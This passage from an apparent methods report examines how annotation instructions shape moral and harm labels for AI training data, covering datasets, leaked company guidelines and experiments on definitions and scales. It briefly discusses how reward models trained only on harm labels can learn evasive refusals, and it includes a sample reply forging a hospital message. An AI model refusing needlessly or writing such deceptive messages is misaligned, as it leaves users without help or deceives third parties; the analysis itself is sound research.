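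The third dataset, from *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020), records which moral concerns a tweet expresses, not whether anything is right or wrong. Thirteen undergraduates labelled 35,108 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. They could choose any of ten categories in five pairs (care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation), or mark the tweet as non-moral.

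The category names are easy to misread. "Harm" means that the writer is concerned about harm, so a tweet condemning an assault would get the label even if the tweet itself is harmless. Using these labels to remove harmful text from training data would remove many objections to harm.

Hoover and colleagues trained the students repeatedly. Early on, the students discussed disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. They were supposed to aim for consistency but avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement. The researchers feared that too much pressure to agree would suppress real variation. But when they combined the answers, they counted a category as present if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, so ties counted as present. Ties made up 61% of the election labels decided by an even number of annotators.

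Agreement was low, with Fleiss's kappa across all the categories ranging from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for tweets about Black Lives Matter. Hoover and colleagues are too generous in describing agreement as reasonably high on an adjusted kappa designed for rare categories. The adjusted kappa always sets chance agreement at 50%, so it is a rescaled percentage of agreement. The two annotators who agreed on 85% of the preachy replies had an ordinary kappa of 0.48, but their adjusted kappa would be 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. For purity in a set of tweets from hate speech research, the ordinary kappa is 0.10 and the adjusted one is 0.98. Only 6 of those 4,961 tweets received the purity label, so the students were agreeing almost entirely about its absence.

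Ten of the 13 students described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative, which could affect how they labeled tweets about race and elections. The researchers published each annotator's politics and moral values along with the labels, so that others can check for such effects. Few projects publish this information about their annotators, and more should.

The wedding item shows how much the three questions differ.

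| | ETHICS (commonsense part) | Social Chemistry 101 | Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | Which rules of thumb apply? | Which moral concerns does the writer express? |
| Disputed cases | Removed | Kept as separate rules, which may conflict | Kept, then settled by a vote in which ties count as yes |
| Agreement | High by design, because low-agreement items are gone | Annotators' estimates of how many people share each rule | Fleiss's kappa from 0.16 to 0.38, depending on the subject |
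| "I missed my sister's wedding for a work deadline" | Probably discarded | "It's wrong to put work before family"; "It's okay to protect your job" | Perhaps loyalty or betrayal, or non-moral |

Combining datasets can easily hide these differences. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a "textbook" of everyday ethics that converts ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and two other collections into a single question-and-answer format. In that format, one annotator's rule of thumb looks the same as a verdict that several people checked, unless each item is still labeled with its source.

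### What disappears with the disputed cases

Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it. This is a sensible design for a test that needs one correct answer per question. The researchers say the dataset is for measuring a model's moral knowledge and isn't large enough to teach it soundly.

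However, the resulting score covers only the easy cases, where people agree. Suppose that people agree on 600 out of 1,000 scenarios and split 60 to 40 on each of the rest. A model that gets 95% of the agreed cases right will have a published score of 95%. Even if it always picks the majority answer on the disputed cases, it will match a randomly chosen person on only 60% of them. Its overall rate of agreement is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%, and much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among people, which no model could remove.

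The filtered data also causes a problem in training, because it contains thousands of confident verdicts and no questions on which people disagree. If someone then asks the model about the wedding, nothing in the labels has trained it to answer that reasonable people disagree.

Filtering does not reliably remove disputes either. Suppose designers keep an item only if five workers give the same answer. If 80% of people think an act is wrong, all five workers will call it wrong about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the item will be kept as clear-cut although one person in five disagrees. The result also depends on who the workers are. ETHICS used English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. If they share a view about what people owe their families, questions about it will pass the filter even if people elsewhere would dispute the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge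 that future work should cover more languages and countries, and they estimated agreement with Indian annotators separately.

The filter doesn't separate confusing scenarios from morally disputed ones, and neither does HelpSteer3's removal of items with large disagreements. Keeping the rejected items in a separate file, with every vote, takes almost no extra work.

### Four ways to ask about a reply

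A model's reply is harder to judge than a described action because the annotator also has to consider the request. Explaining how burglars work can be acceptable, and refusing a request can be wrong if it leaves someone without help they need. Between 2022 and 2024, developers and researchers published four influential ways to ask annotators whether a reply is ethical.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In one task, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Such instructions are quick to explain and can capture kinds of harm the designers never thought of. But Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers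 only about 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is near 50%. According to Coyne, questions this bare could fit any of his three roles, so the low agreement could reflect carelessness, different morals or different ideas of the job.

DeepMind wrote 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow, including bans on threats, insults and medical advice (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). An annotator received one rule and tried to get the model to break it. The researchers then collected judgements on whether it had. Annotators separately chose which replies they preferred. Checking one rule at a time shows which rules a model breaks and lets researchers improve the wording of each. However, a plainly unethical reply can still pass if nobody wrote a rule against it.

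OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and told them how to prioritize the three. In the final evaluations, "harmless" meant that a reply should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Harmlessness and truthfulness usually outweighed helpfulness, except when a reply was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as therapy or medical advice. For borderline cases, contractors asked themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. These instructions settle many conflicts that an open question would leave to each contractor's judgment, but contractors must still decide what counts as "much more" or "slightly less".

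For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Peking University had annotators check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and "non-violent unethical behavior". An answer was safe only if it fell into none of them. Annotators then compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they did not have to rank one above the other. A successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), has 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

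Small errors add up faster on a long checklist. If annotators wrongly tick each of 14 categories 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will label about 13% of harmless answers unsafe. The leniency gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found may be smaller here, because anyone ticking "self-harm" or "terrorism" knows they are calling the answer unsafe.

### One borderline request in all four formats

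Suppose the user from the wedding example writes again: "My sister still won't answer. Write her a text that looks like it's from Mum, saying Mum's in hospital, so she'll ring me." The model produces three replies.

- **Forgery:** "It's Mum. I'm in hospital. Please ring home as soon as you get this."
- **Refusal:** "I can't help with that."
- **Alternative:** "I won't write that, because it would frighten her and make you harder to trust. You could send this: 'I'm sorry I wasn't there. I'd like to hear how it was for you, whenever you're ready.'"

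The request is borderline because the aim is reconciliation and the lie would probably come out within the hour. One careful annotator might give these labels.

| Format | Labels | What they record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question: "Which reply is more harmful?" | The forgery, in both comparisons that include it; a guess between the other two | An order | The reason, and whether any reply is acceptable |
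| Rules, checked one at a time | The forgery breaks "Do not help the user deceive someone"; the others break no rule | Which rule applies | How serious the breach is, and any fault without a rule |
| Order of priority | Alternative, then refusal, then forgery | A verdict that already weighs help against harm | How much weight each consideration had |
| Categories, with separate comparisons | Forgery: unsafe, non-violent unethical behaviour, minor. The others: safe. Most helpful: forgery, then alternative, then refusal | The kind of harm, its severity, and the conflict with helpfulness | Who would be harmed, and how to weigh the conflict |

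A second annotator might regard the forgery as a white lie. She could follow the InstructGPT evaluation rules and still rank it first, reasoning that it is far more helpful than a refusal, only slightly more harmful, and about a family quarrel rather than a high-stakes subject. The annotators would differ only on whether frightening the sister is a slight harm, but their rankings would look like a general disagreement about ethics. If both had followed the instructions for InstructGPT's training data, which put helpfulness to the user first, even the stricter annotator might have ranked the forgery first.

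The difference between the refusal and the alternative matters just as much to a developer, but harm labels barely capture it because neither reply breaks the rule or falls into a harm category. A reward model trained only on these labels gets no signal to score the alternative higher, which is one way a model can learn to be evasive. Sparrow's preference comparisons and the separate helpfulness comparison in BeaverTails both supply the missing information.

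This is another reason to collect separate labels. Asking annotators for a short written reason would fill most of the remaining gaps, but each item would take longer.

Later users of the data may discard the extra detail. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) present a system that detects harmful replies and rewrites them. From both Peking University datasets, they kept pairs with one unsafe and one safe reply and used the safe reply as the example correction. For BeaverTails, they used every such combination. The refusal and the alternative would then count as equally correct rewrites of the forgery, and the pair comparing them would be dropped because both replies are safe.

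Campbell and colleagues also replaced the original harm labels because their own criteria were different, though they kept the questions and replies. Another language model, Granite Guardian, assigned the new labels, which cover six types of harm, including profanity, social bias and unethical behaviour.

### What is known about commercial practice

Information about the instructions that companies use is now fragmentary. Some companies publish the standard their models should meet, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), although OpenAI says that the public version may not include every detail and that its models do not yet fully follow it. Such a standard describes how the model should behave, but annotators still need to know how to handle doubtful cases. NVIDIA published its annotators' guidelines for HelpSteer3 in 2025, but they require annotators to skip unethical requests.

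OpenAI's Project Lily also has contractors pass some difficult cases on to others, under its rule on escalating safety concerns. The guide quoted by Cox says an excellent response should show an understanding of the user's intent, give helpful and accurate assistance, and have a warm and natural style. By that definition alone, the forged text message would score well, because it does what the user wants in a natural style. Someone else would consider it only if the contractor recognised a lie to a relative as a safety concern.

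A much more detailed document came from Surge AI, the labelling company that audited GoEmotions. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes 83 pages of "Updated Safety Guidance", dated July 2024, which anyone with the link could open. Inc. presents it as guidance for contract workers who train chatbots. After Inc. contacted Surge AI, the company took the document down and said that it was several years old, was "purely for our internal research" and used deliberately provocative examples. It was updated a year before the article appeared, but could have been written years earlier. Readers can't tell from the article which chatbots it affected, if any.

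The document is still useful as an example of how to write moral rules, because it pairs similar requests that call for different treatment.

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
| Instructions for making a 3D-printed gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how weapons compare |
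| An essay claiming that all gay people push an "agenda" | A joke about gay people that doesn't insult them |

The pairs show annotators where the boundary lies, and for the joke the document adds that the user may simply want inoffensive humour. In the burglary pair, the label depends on whether the request says "do I" or "do people". A burglar can easily switch to "do people", while a locked-out office manager who writes "do I" gets a refusal. Thomas Le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour, told Inc. that annotators have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous. Under this rule they judge the wording of the request instead, which is easier to label consistently but is a poor guide to intent.

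Other rules leave annotators less room for judgment. Medical advice was "always prohibited", and annotators were to favour a standard reply referring the user to a professional. The instructions classed claims that AI would take over the world as unrelated to safety. Le Bonniec sees this as a sign of a "techno-solutionist" outlook. That may be right, but the rule could also reflect the annotators' narrower task of finding dangerous content. A chatbot's claim about an AI takeover isn't dangerous in the way that instructions for a weapon are.

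According to the introduction, most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before, and annotators who marked replies unsafe despite personally considering them fine might be misreading the rules or "overthinking it". This prompted annotators to recheck their reading of the rules when their own opinion was more lenient, but not when they found a permitted reply offensive. Labels made under such an instruction would reflect both the company's policy and the annotator's own tolerance.

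"Illegal" is also an imprecise term. The guidance forbade chatbots to encourage harmful illegal behaviour, but laws differ between countries, as Futurism points out. An annotator in one country may be labelling a reply for a user in another.

The instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok were more openly political. According to CBS News, a Business Insider investigation found that xAI told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was supposed to avoid imposing opinions that confirm or deny a user's bias, and to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Annotators can follow both of these last two instructions if they know which debates the evidence has settled, but without a test for that, they will reach different judgments. CBS News does not establish how far the tutors' labels affected Grok's behaviour.

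### Whose morals end up in the model

Critics of detailed instructions object that they build one company's morals into a product that people use worldwide. Leaked documents contain many examples these critics can cite. *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) describes Meta's "Content Risk Standards," a 200-page document for the people who build and train its chatbots. The document listed as acceptable both romantic or sensual chats with children and a racist claim about intelligence. A written rule can put such an error into all of the labels, while a single annotator with the same views would affect only a small share.

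The usual reply is that leaving the terms undefined hands the moral choice to whoever the company hires, and the evidence supports this. When Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, its crowdworkers often chose differently from its researchers, and the model learned from the crowdworkers' choices. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with a one-sentence definition agreed with one another no more than those who reported their feelings. Even without written definitions, the company keeps a good deal of control because it does the hiring. OpenAI, for example, chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how well their answers on a screening test matched its researchers' own.

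But this reply shows only that somebody's moral views will shape the labels. It doesn't show why those views should be the company's, as its supporters sometimes want it to. Asking a large and varied group an open question at least lets different views compete, which a single rule does not. Forty contractors, or whichever crowdworkers accept a task that week, are not such a group, and they don't meet Coyne's conditions for authority either.

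The better argument for written rules, made by Röttger and colleagues, is that people can examine and challenge them. Meta's document is an example. After Reuters reported on it, the company called the passage about children "erroneous and inconsistent" with its policies. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Meta's contractors then received new guidelines. No journalist could have exposed the same fault if several hundred annotators had been relying on unwritten intuitions. But the public learned of the Surge AI, xAI and Meta rules only because somebody leaked them or forgot to restrict a link.

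Vague but loaded instructions let both the company's preference and the annotators' own politics into the labels. Annotators told to "look for woke ideology" know which political direction to worry about but must decide for themselves what counts, so nobody can later say which rule a rejected reply broke. A question about evidence would be easier to apply and to challenge: "Underline any claim that the reply presents as settled. Does reliable evidence settle it, or do informed people still disagree? (settled / disputed / can't tell)" It applies equally to claims that appeal to the left and to the right.

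Responsibility is also harder to trace when a developer hires annotators through a contractor. Another Surge AI document listed websites that workers on an Anthropic project should or shouldn't use as sources. According to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, Anthropic said that the contractor had made the list without its involvement and that it had not known the list existed. If that is accurate, contractors may set some of the standards behind a model's labels without the knowledge of its developer or users. Developers can prevent this by requiring contractors to submit every instruction for approval, including spreadsheets and answers in chat channels, and by keeping a dated copy of each with the approver's name.

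## Wording the definitions, examples and questions

Annotators judge a text against whatever their instructions describe, so two projects that both ask about "harm" can end up with labels for different things. Researchers have varied the concept and length of a definition, the examples, the question, the scale and the order of the items to see how the labels change. Most of these experiments used news articles, hate speech or film reviews, and hardly any asked about warmth or morals, so they are a better guide to which choices matter than to how large the effects are.

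### The concept behind the name

The clearest evidence comes from a media bias study, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), in which 354 people in the United States rated 300 news articles for four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias (what an article omits, adds or gives space to). For each kind, the researchers took three concepts from earlier work and wrote a short and a long definition of each, making 24 definitions in all. Each participant rated six articles using one randomly chosen definition per kind of bias.

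The three definitions of "linguistic bias" described different things: loaded word choice, grammar that hides who did something, and demeaning labels for people. "Disability benefits were cut by 8%" is biased under the grammar definition because it leaves out the minister who cut them. It contains no loaded word or demeaning label, so it is not biased under the other two.

Participants rated their agreement that an article contained each kind of bias from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). For linguistic bias, the average was 3.77 under the word choice definitions, 3.40 under the grammar definitions and 2.97 under the label definitions. For gender bias, it was 2.33 when the definition concerned who appears as an expert, and about 2.0 when it concerned stereotypes or irrelevant personal details. The concept used in the definition also had a statistically significant effect on ratings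 of political and context bias, but the largest differences between averages were only about 0.2.

Wessel and colleagues overstate the effect of the concept when they call it a primary driver of divergence between annotations. It explained 4.4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and about 1% or less for the other three. The researchers also made the concepts as distinct as they reasonably could, so subtler differences between definitions may matter less. The shift is still a problem for anyone building a dataset, because it pushes ratings in one direction and hiring more annotators won't average it out.

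People who shared a definition didn't agree closely either. For some of the articles, between two and four participants used the same definition, and their alpha was 0.39 overall. It was 0.56 for political bias, 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Political bias also had the smallest shift between definitions, perhaps because participants already shared an idea of what it meant. Participants reopened the definitions of political and gender bias about 6.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for context and linguistic bias. But they agreed least about gender bias, so annotators can feel sure what a word means and still understand it differently from one another. More confident participants gave more extreme ratings, but the researchers found no sign that they agreed more with one another, so designers shouldn't give confident answers extra weight.

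Words for ethics and emotion are at least as open to rival definitions. "Harmful" can refer to a reply's likely consequences, the offence it causes or a rule it breaks. Wessel and colleagues expect their result to hold for other subjective labels, and the general point probably carries over. The effect may differ in size, because replies are shorter than news articles and many projects train their annotators, which Wessel and colleagues did not do. Designers can measure the effect for their own subject by having annotators label a sample under two definitions.

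The researchers also had four language models rate every article under all 24 definitions. The table shows the largest gap between the average ratings for any two concepts.

| Kind of bias | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Political | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
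| Context | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The definition affected the models more than the people in every case except Llama's ratings of gender bias, which were close to 1 whatever the definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models follow the wording more literally. People may also have read the definitions less carefully. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, found a similar difference for offensive language and hate speech. Changes to the task's design affected the models' labels roughly twice as much as people's, although the two groups didn't face the same changes.

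Two models may agree with each other but differ from people. The ratings by GPT-4o and Claude correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but the correlations between model and human ratings were only 0.26 to 0.51. Some of that gap is due to noise in the human ratings.

### Why longer definitions may not raise agreement

The short definitions in the media bias experiment had a sentence or two and one example. The long ones added explanation and two more examples of the same kind. The long definitions significantly changed ratings only for linguistic bias, where the average rose from 3.24 to 3.50. Agreement was slightly higher with the long definitions (0.40) than with the short ones (0.35).

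Giving annotators a definition may not help either. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees. Twenty-five saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

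People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. They also gave the same answer about hate speech and banning 96.4% of the time. The definition came from Twitter's rules on what users may not do, so they may have applied it to both questions. The definition influenced their answers, but they still interpreted the tweets differently. The study was small, but its result matches that of the control group in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where a one-sentence definition also failed to produce agreement.

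Annotators using Röttger's detailed guidelines, by contrast, had very high agreement, probably because the guidelines settled cases that a definition leaves open. Twitter's definition lists protected groups and forbids people to "directly attack" them, but it doesn't define an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example of someone writing that refugees "will live off our money", which is sweeping and perhaps unfair, but not clearly hate speech. A rule about generalisations would help an annotator decide this case, but more text about why hatred is wrong wouldn't. The long definitions in the media bias experiment deliberately contained no such rules, so its results don't show that these rules are useless.

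*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) offers some support for this explanation. Two annotators who answered only "Is the tweet toxic or offensive?" for 400 tweets had a kappa of 0.52. Another two, who had detailed criteria for whether a tweet targeted someone and how aggressive it was, had a kappa of 0.75. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second pair were linguistics students trained for the task, while the first pair included a marketing student. The criteria also changed what the labels measured, since annotators from different pairs had kappas of only 0.29 to 0.40 with each other. The criteria add half a point to a tweet's aggression score for commands such as "Shut the door". Annotators can apply that rule consistently, but it is doubtful whether the points measure how hurtful a tweet is.

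Changing the term doesn't reliably raise agreement either. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label comments as toxic, abusive, offensive or hateful, or as any of the four. The examples stayed the same, and only the term and its definition changed. Agreement was low throughout and varied between repetitions, though it was steadier for "toxic" and the combined category. Some of this variation could be because each repetition used different comments and sometimes different annotators. In *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, Korre (2025) had annotators apply the hate speech laws of three countries and found that even these left room for subjective interpretation.

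### What annotators take from examples

Annotators also learn from examples, and sometimes pick up patterns the designers didn't intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, as did about 61% of the questions workers then wrote. For one set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the test data.

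The workers might have used "how long" even without seeing it in the examples, because it is a natural way to ask about duration. To test this, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions with and without seeing examples. The students used "how long" in 68% of their questions when they saw examples and 38% when they didn't. In a second task, 32% of the questions asked for a name when the students saw examples, compared with 8% when they didn't. The test was small, but it suggests that people copied the examples and that the task's subject explains only part of the pattern.

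The annotators in this study wrote questions and didn't label anything, and the researchers compared instructions with and without examples, not levels of detail. Wessel and colleagues therefore misdescribe the study when they cite it as evidence that guidelines with different amounts of detail produce different labels, and that more detail doesn't necessarily help. The findings apply most directly to annotators who write replies for a model to imitate. If every sample reply in the instructions begins with "I'm sorry to hear that", many of the annotators' replies probably will too. The study supports only a suspicion that examples affect labels in a similar way. For instance, annotators who see three cruel replies that all contain an insult may start looking for insults instead of cruelty.

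Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the use of examples in a task closer to labelling. Annotators marked the words in 100 film reviews that showed whether each review was positive or negative. The researchers tried four vague instructions, such as asking for words that "support" the reviewer's sentiment. They also tried a vague instruction with four sample annotations, and a precise instruction to mark a word only if removing it would make the annotator less confident about the sentiment.

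| Instruction | Average share of words marked |
|---|---|
| Vague, without examples (four wordings) | 29–38% |
| Vague, with examples that mark a few key words | 36% |
| Vague, with examples that mark long phrases | 45% |
| Precise test: would removing the word lower your confidence? | 21% |

Examples with long phrases led annotators to mark more text than the vague wordings did, but examples with a few key words didn't lead them to mark less. Neither set of examples raised agreement. The removal test produced the shortest markings and the highest agreement. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 commonsense questions, the removal test again produced the shortest markings, but most of the other results did not hold. The researchers suggest that annotators already agreed more on these questions, which were shorter and less subjective. The evidence for a precise test is therefore promising,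 but it rests on one of two datasets, and neither involved a moral judgement.

Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples to limit copying, perhaps by giving each annotator a different random selection. Adding more examples may not be enough, because workers exaggerated the patterns in the examples even in some datasets that had many. Random selection suits annotators who write text, but it is riskier for those who apply a common standard, because two people who see different borderline examples may learn different boundaries. A reasonable compromise is to show everyone the same borderline cases and vary the wording and subjects of the easy ones.

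### The question and what comes before it

The removal test probably helped because it gave annotators a way to decide, which the word "support" did not. Splitting a broad question into narrower ones can help in a similar way. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) advises designers to leave the label "hate speech" out of the form because each annotator may have a different threshold for it. In a pilot, its multi-layer labelling scheme appeared to produce higher agreement than a yes/no choice.

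Some projects ask the narrower questions in stages. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) describes a form on which annotators first judge whether a comment is offensive, based on its pejorative wording, and then, only if it is, whether it targets a group. This saves time, but annotators may skip the second question for a politely worded comment that demeans a group. Asking both questions about every comment takes longer but avoids this problem. Narrow questions can also make the final labels harsher, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when they asked annotators about features instead of violations.

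A preliminary task can also change annotators' answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared two groups of annotators, one of which first completed a task meant to draw on their lived experience. That group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12, compared with 2.78), and its labels for each item varied more. Ratings were higher even among people without relevant lived experience. This effect may be useful in a descriptive project but would be a fault in a prescriptive one. The figures don't show which group's ratings were more accurate.

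### Scales and the order of items

Replacing yes/no questions with a scale may not improve agreement. Ross and colleagues suggest recording how hateful a message is, because annotators may draw the line between "yes" and "no" in different places. In their own study, however, agreement on a six-point scale for offensiveness was about as low as on the yes/no questions.

The steps of a scale need definitions too. The media bias experiment used steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which mix the amount of bias with the annotator's certainty. An annotator who is sure that an article is slightly biased could reasonably choose 6, while another who sees the same bias chooses 3 because it is slight. With steps such as "none", "slight" and "severe", each with an example, annotators would rate only the amount of bias. This advice follows common practice, and none of the experiments here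 compared the two kinds of scale.

Annotators don't need a threshold in best–worst scaling, because they only pick the highest and lowest items in a group. *Ruddit* (2021) used this method to score the offensiveness of Reddit comments for a dataset. It deliberately defined offensiveness broadly, covering everything from name-calling to hurtful sarcasm, and encouraged annotators to follow their instincts. A developer who wants to block unacceptable replies would still need to choose a cut-off.

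Order effects also occur outside emotion labelling. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones. The paper cites studies that found similar effects for product reviews and hate speech. If the items are shuffled separately for each annotator, the effect remains and appears as extra disagreement between annotators. Keeping an example of each step of the scale visible throughout the task might make people's standards steadier, but that is untested here.

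The order of the answer buttons may also affect which labels annotators choose. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling tweets and raises the possibility that people chose "hate speech" more readily when its button came first, although it did not test order directly. Designers can easily guard against this by varying the order between annotators.

Fatigue is harder to detect. In the media bias experiment, participants spent 41% less time reading the sixth article than the first, but their ratings didn't drift up or down. They may have read faster because of practice, or become less careful in a way that didn't change the average rating.

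### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose annotators read a user's message and a model's reply, then answer the question "Is this reply harmful or insensitive? (yes / no)". Two annotators can both answer yes for unrelated reasons, and a third might answer no because the reply is tactless but safe.

The first change is to split the question into "Is this reply harmful?" and "Is this reply insensitive?" Hou's comparison and the hate speech pilot by Assimakopoulos and colleagues weakly support this. The stronger reason for the split is that nobody can recover both answers from a single label.

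The designers then need to choose a concept for each word. This change has the best experimental support, because Wessel and colleagues showed that the choice of concept changes ratings. For harm, the designers might choose the likely consequences of what the reply encourages and ask, "Does the reply encourage an action that is likely to cause serious harm?" Asking about likely rather than possible harm also limits speculation, which led OpenAI's researchers to drop their question about potential harm. Insensitivity could mean a harsh tone or a failure to take the user's feelings seriously. The designers choose the second and ask, "Does the reply dismiss a feeling or loss that the user mentions?"

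This project wants one standard, so the instructions include the sentence "Apply these definitions even if you would personally answer differently." Röttger's experiment supports using this sentence with detailed guidelines, but didn't test it on its own. The designers also add a boundary to each definition to settle cases that annotators would otherwise decide for themselves. The studies by Röttger and Hou offer only indirect evidence for these boundaries.

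Annotators are also asked to underline the words that led them to each "yes". The experts in Kumar's study agreed more about qualities with a visible sign in the text, and Chiang and Lee found that a precise test can help, but neither study tested underlining.

Each question gets a positive, a negative and a borderline example. There is good evidence that examples influence annotators but little that they raise agreement, so the choice of these three types is based mostly on practice. There is some reason to include borderline examples, because for three of the four kinds of media bias, ratings shifted most between definitions for articles near the middle of the scale. The examples cover different subjects, and the answer to one borderline example is "yes" and to the other "no", so that annotators don't learn to answer all doubtful cases the same way.

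The last addition, an "unsure" option, is based only on practice. Boudoua and colleagues recommend it, but no experiment described here tested its effect. Asking annotators why they are unsure is worthwhile because missing information and an unclear definition need different remedies.

| | Harm | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the reply encourage an action that is likely to cause serious harm to the user or someone else? Underline the words that do. | Does the reply dismiss a feeling or loss that the user mentions? Underline the words that do, or the user's words that the reply ignores. |
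| Definition | Serious harm is an injury or illness that needs treatment, or a financial loss that the person can't easily recover from. | To dismiss a feeling or loss is to mock it, treat it as unimportant or ignore it. |
| Boundary | Rudeness doesn't count. Neither does describing a danger without encouraging it. | Bad news and disagreement don't count. Ignoring a feeling counts only if the user asks for comfort or mentions something grave, such as a death. |
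| Positive example | A user has stopped taking their epilepsy medicine. "If you feel better without it, stay off it." **Yes:** stopping can cause seizures. | A user's dog died today, and they ask how to cancel its insurance. "At least it was only a dog. Ring the insurer." **Yes:** it belittles the loss. |
| Negative example | A user asks how to give notice on a flat. "Write to the landlord. It's hardly difficult." **No:** it is rude but safe. | A user asks whether to retake an exam they have failed twice. "That must hurt. I doubt a third attempt would go better." **No:** it gives bad news but acknowledges the feeling. |
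| Borderline example | A user is angry with a neighbour who hit someone last week. "Go round tonight and have it out with him." **Yes:** the recent violence makes injury likely. Without it, the answer would be no. | A user who is nervous about flying asks when to leave for the airport. "Leave at 6.15." **No:** they mention the nerves in passing and ask only for a time. |
| Answers | Yes / no / unsure. If unsure, say whether you lack information or the definition doesn't settle the case. | The same |

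The new instruction takes longer to read and should produce more consistent labels, but nobody has tested this combination of changes. It also measures less than the original. Under the vague question, one annotator might see nothing wrong with the reply that tells the user from the wedding example that anyone would have done the same and that the sister will come round, while another might call it insensitive to the sister. Under the new questions, both annotators should answer no twice, because the reply encourages nothing dangerous and takes the user's distress seriously. Their labels would agree but would no longer record that the reply excuses the user and ignores the sister's hurt, which is its main fault. Designers who want to record that fault need a third question.

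## Piloting the instructions and training the annotators

Annotators have to answer the new questions about harm and insensitivity from their wording alone, without knowing which cases the writers had in mind. A pilot shows how annotators interpret that wording before thousands of labels depend on it.

### The pilot cycle

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw 50 to 100 items in the same way as the items for the main project.
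2. Have at least three people label them alone, each in a different order. One of them should have had no part in writing the instructions.
3. Compute agreement separately for each question, and count how often each person answered "yes".
4. Discuss the disagreements and record the cause of each: a slip, a gap in the instructions, missing context or a difference of opinion.
5. Revise the document and note every change.
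6. Repeat with new items until agreement stops rising or reaches a target chosen in advance.
7. Freeze the document, give it a date and version number, and store that number with every label.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) followed a similar cycle in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. Their annotators looked for political arguments on Twitter that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. In one tweet, the writer notes that a woman caught the illness she was vaccinated against, and concludes that the vaccine isn't a "classic" vaccine. The reader has to supply the missing premise that nobody catches the illness after a classic vaccine.

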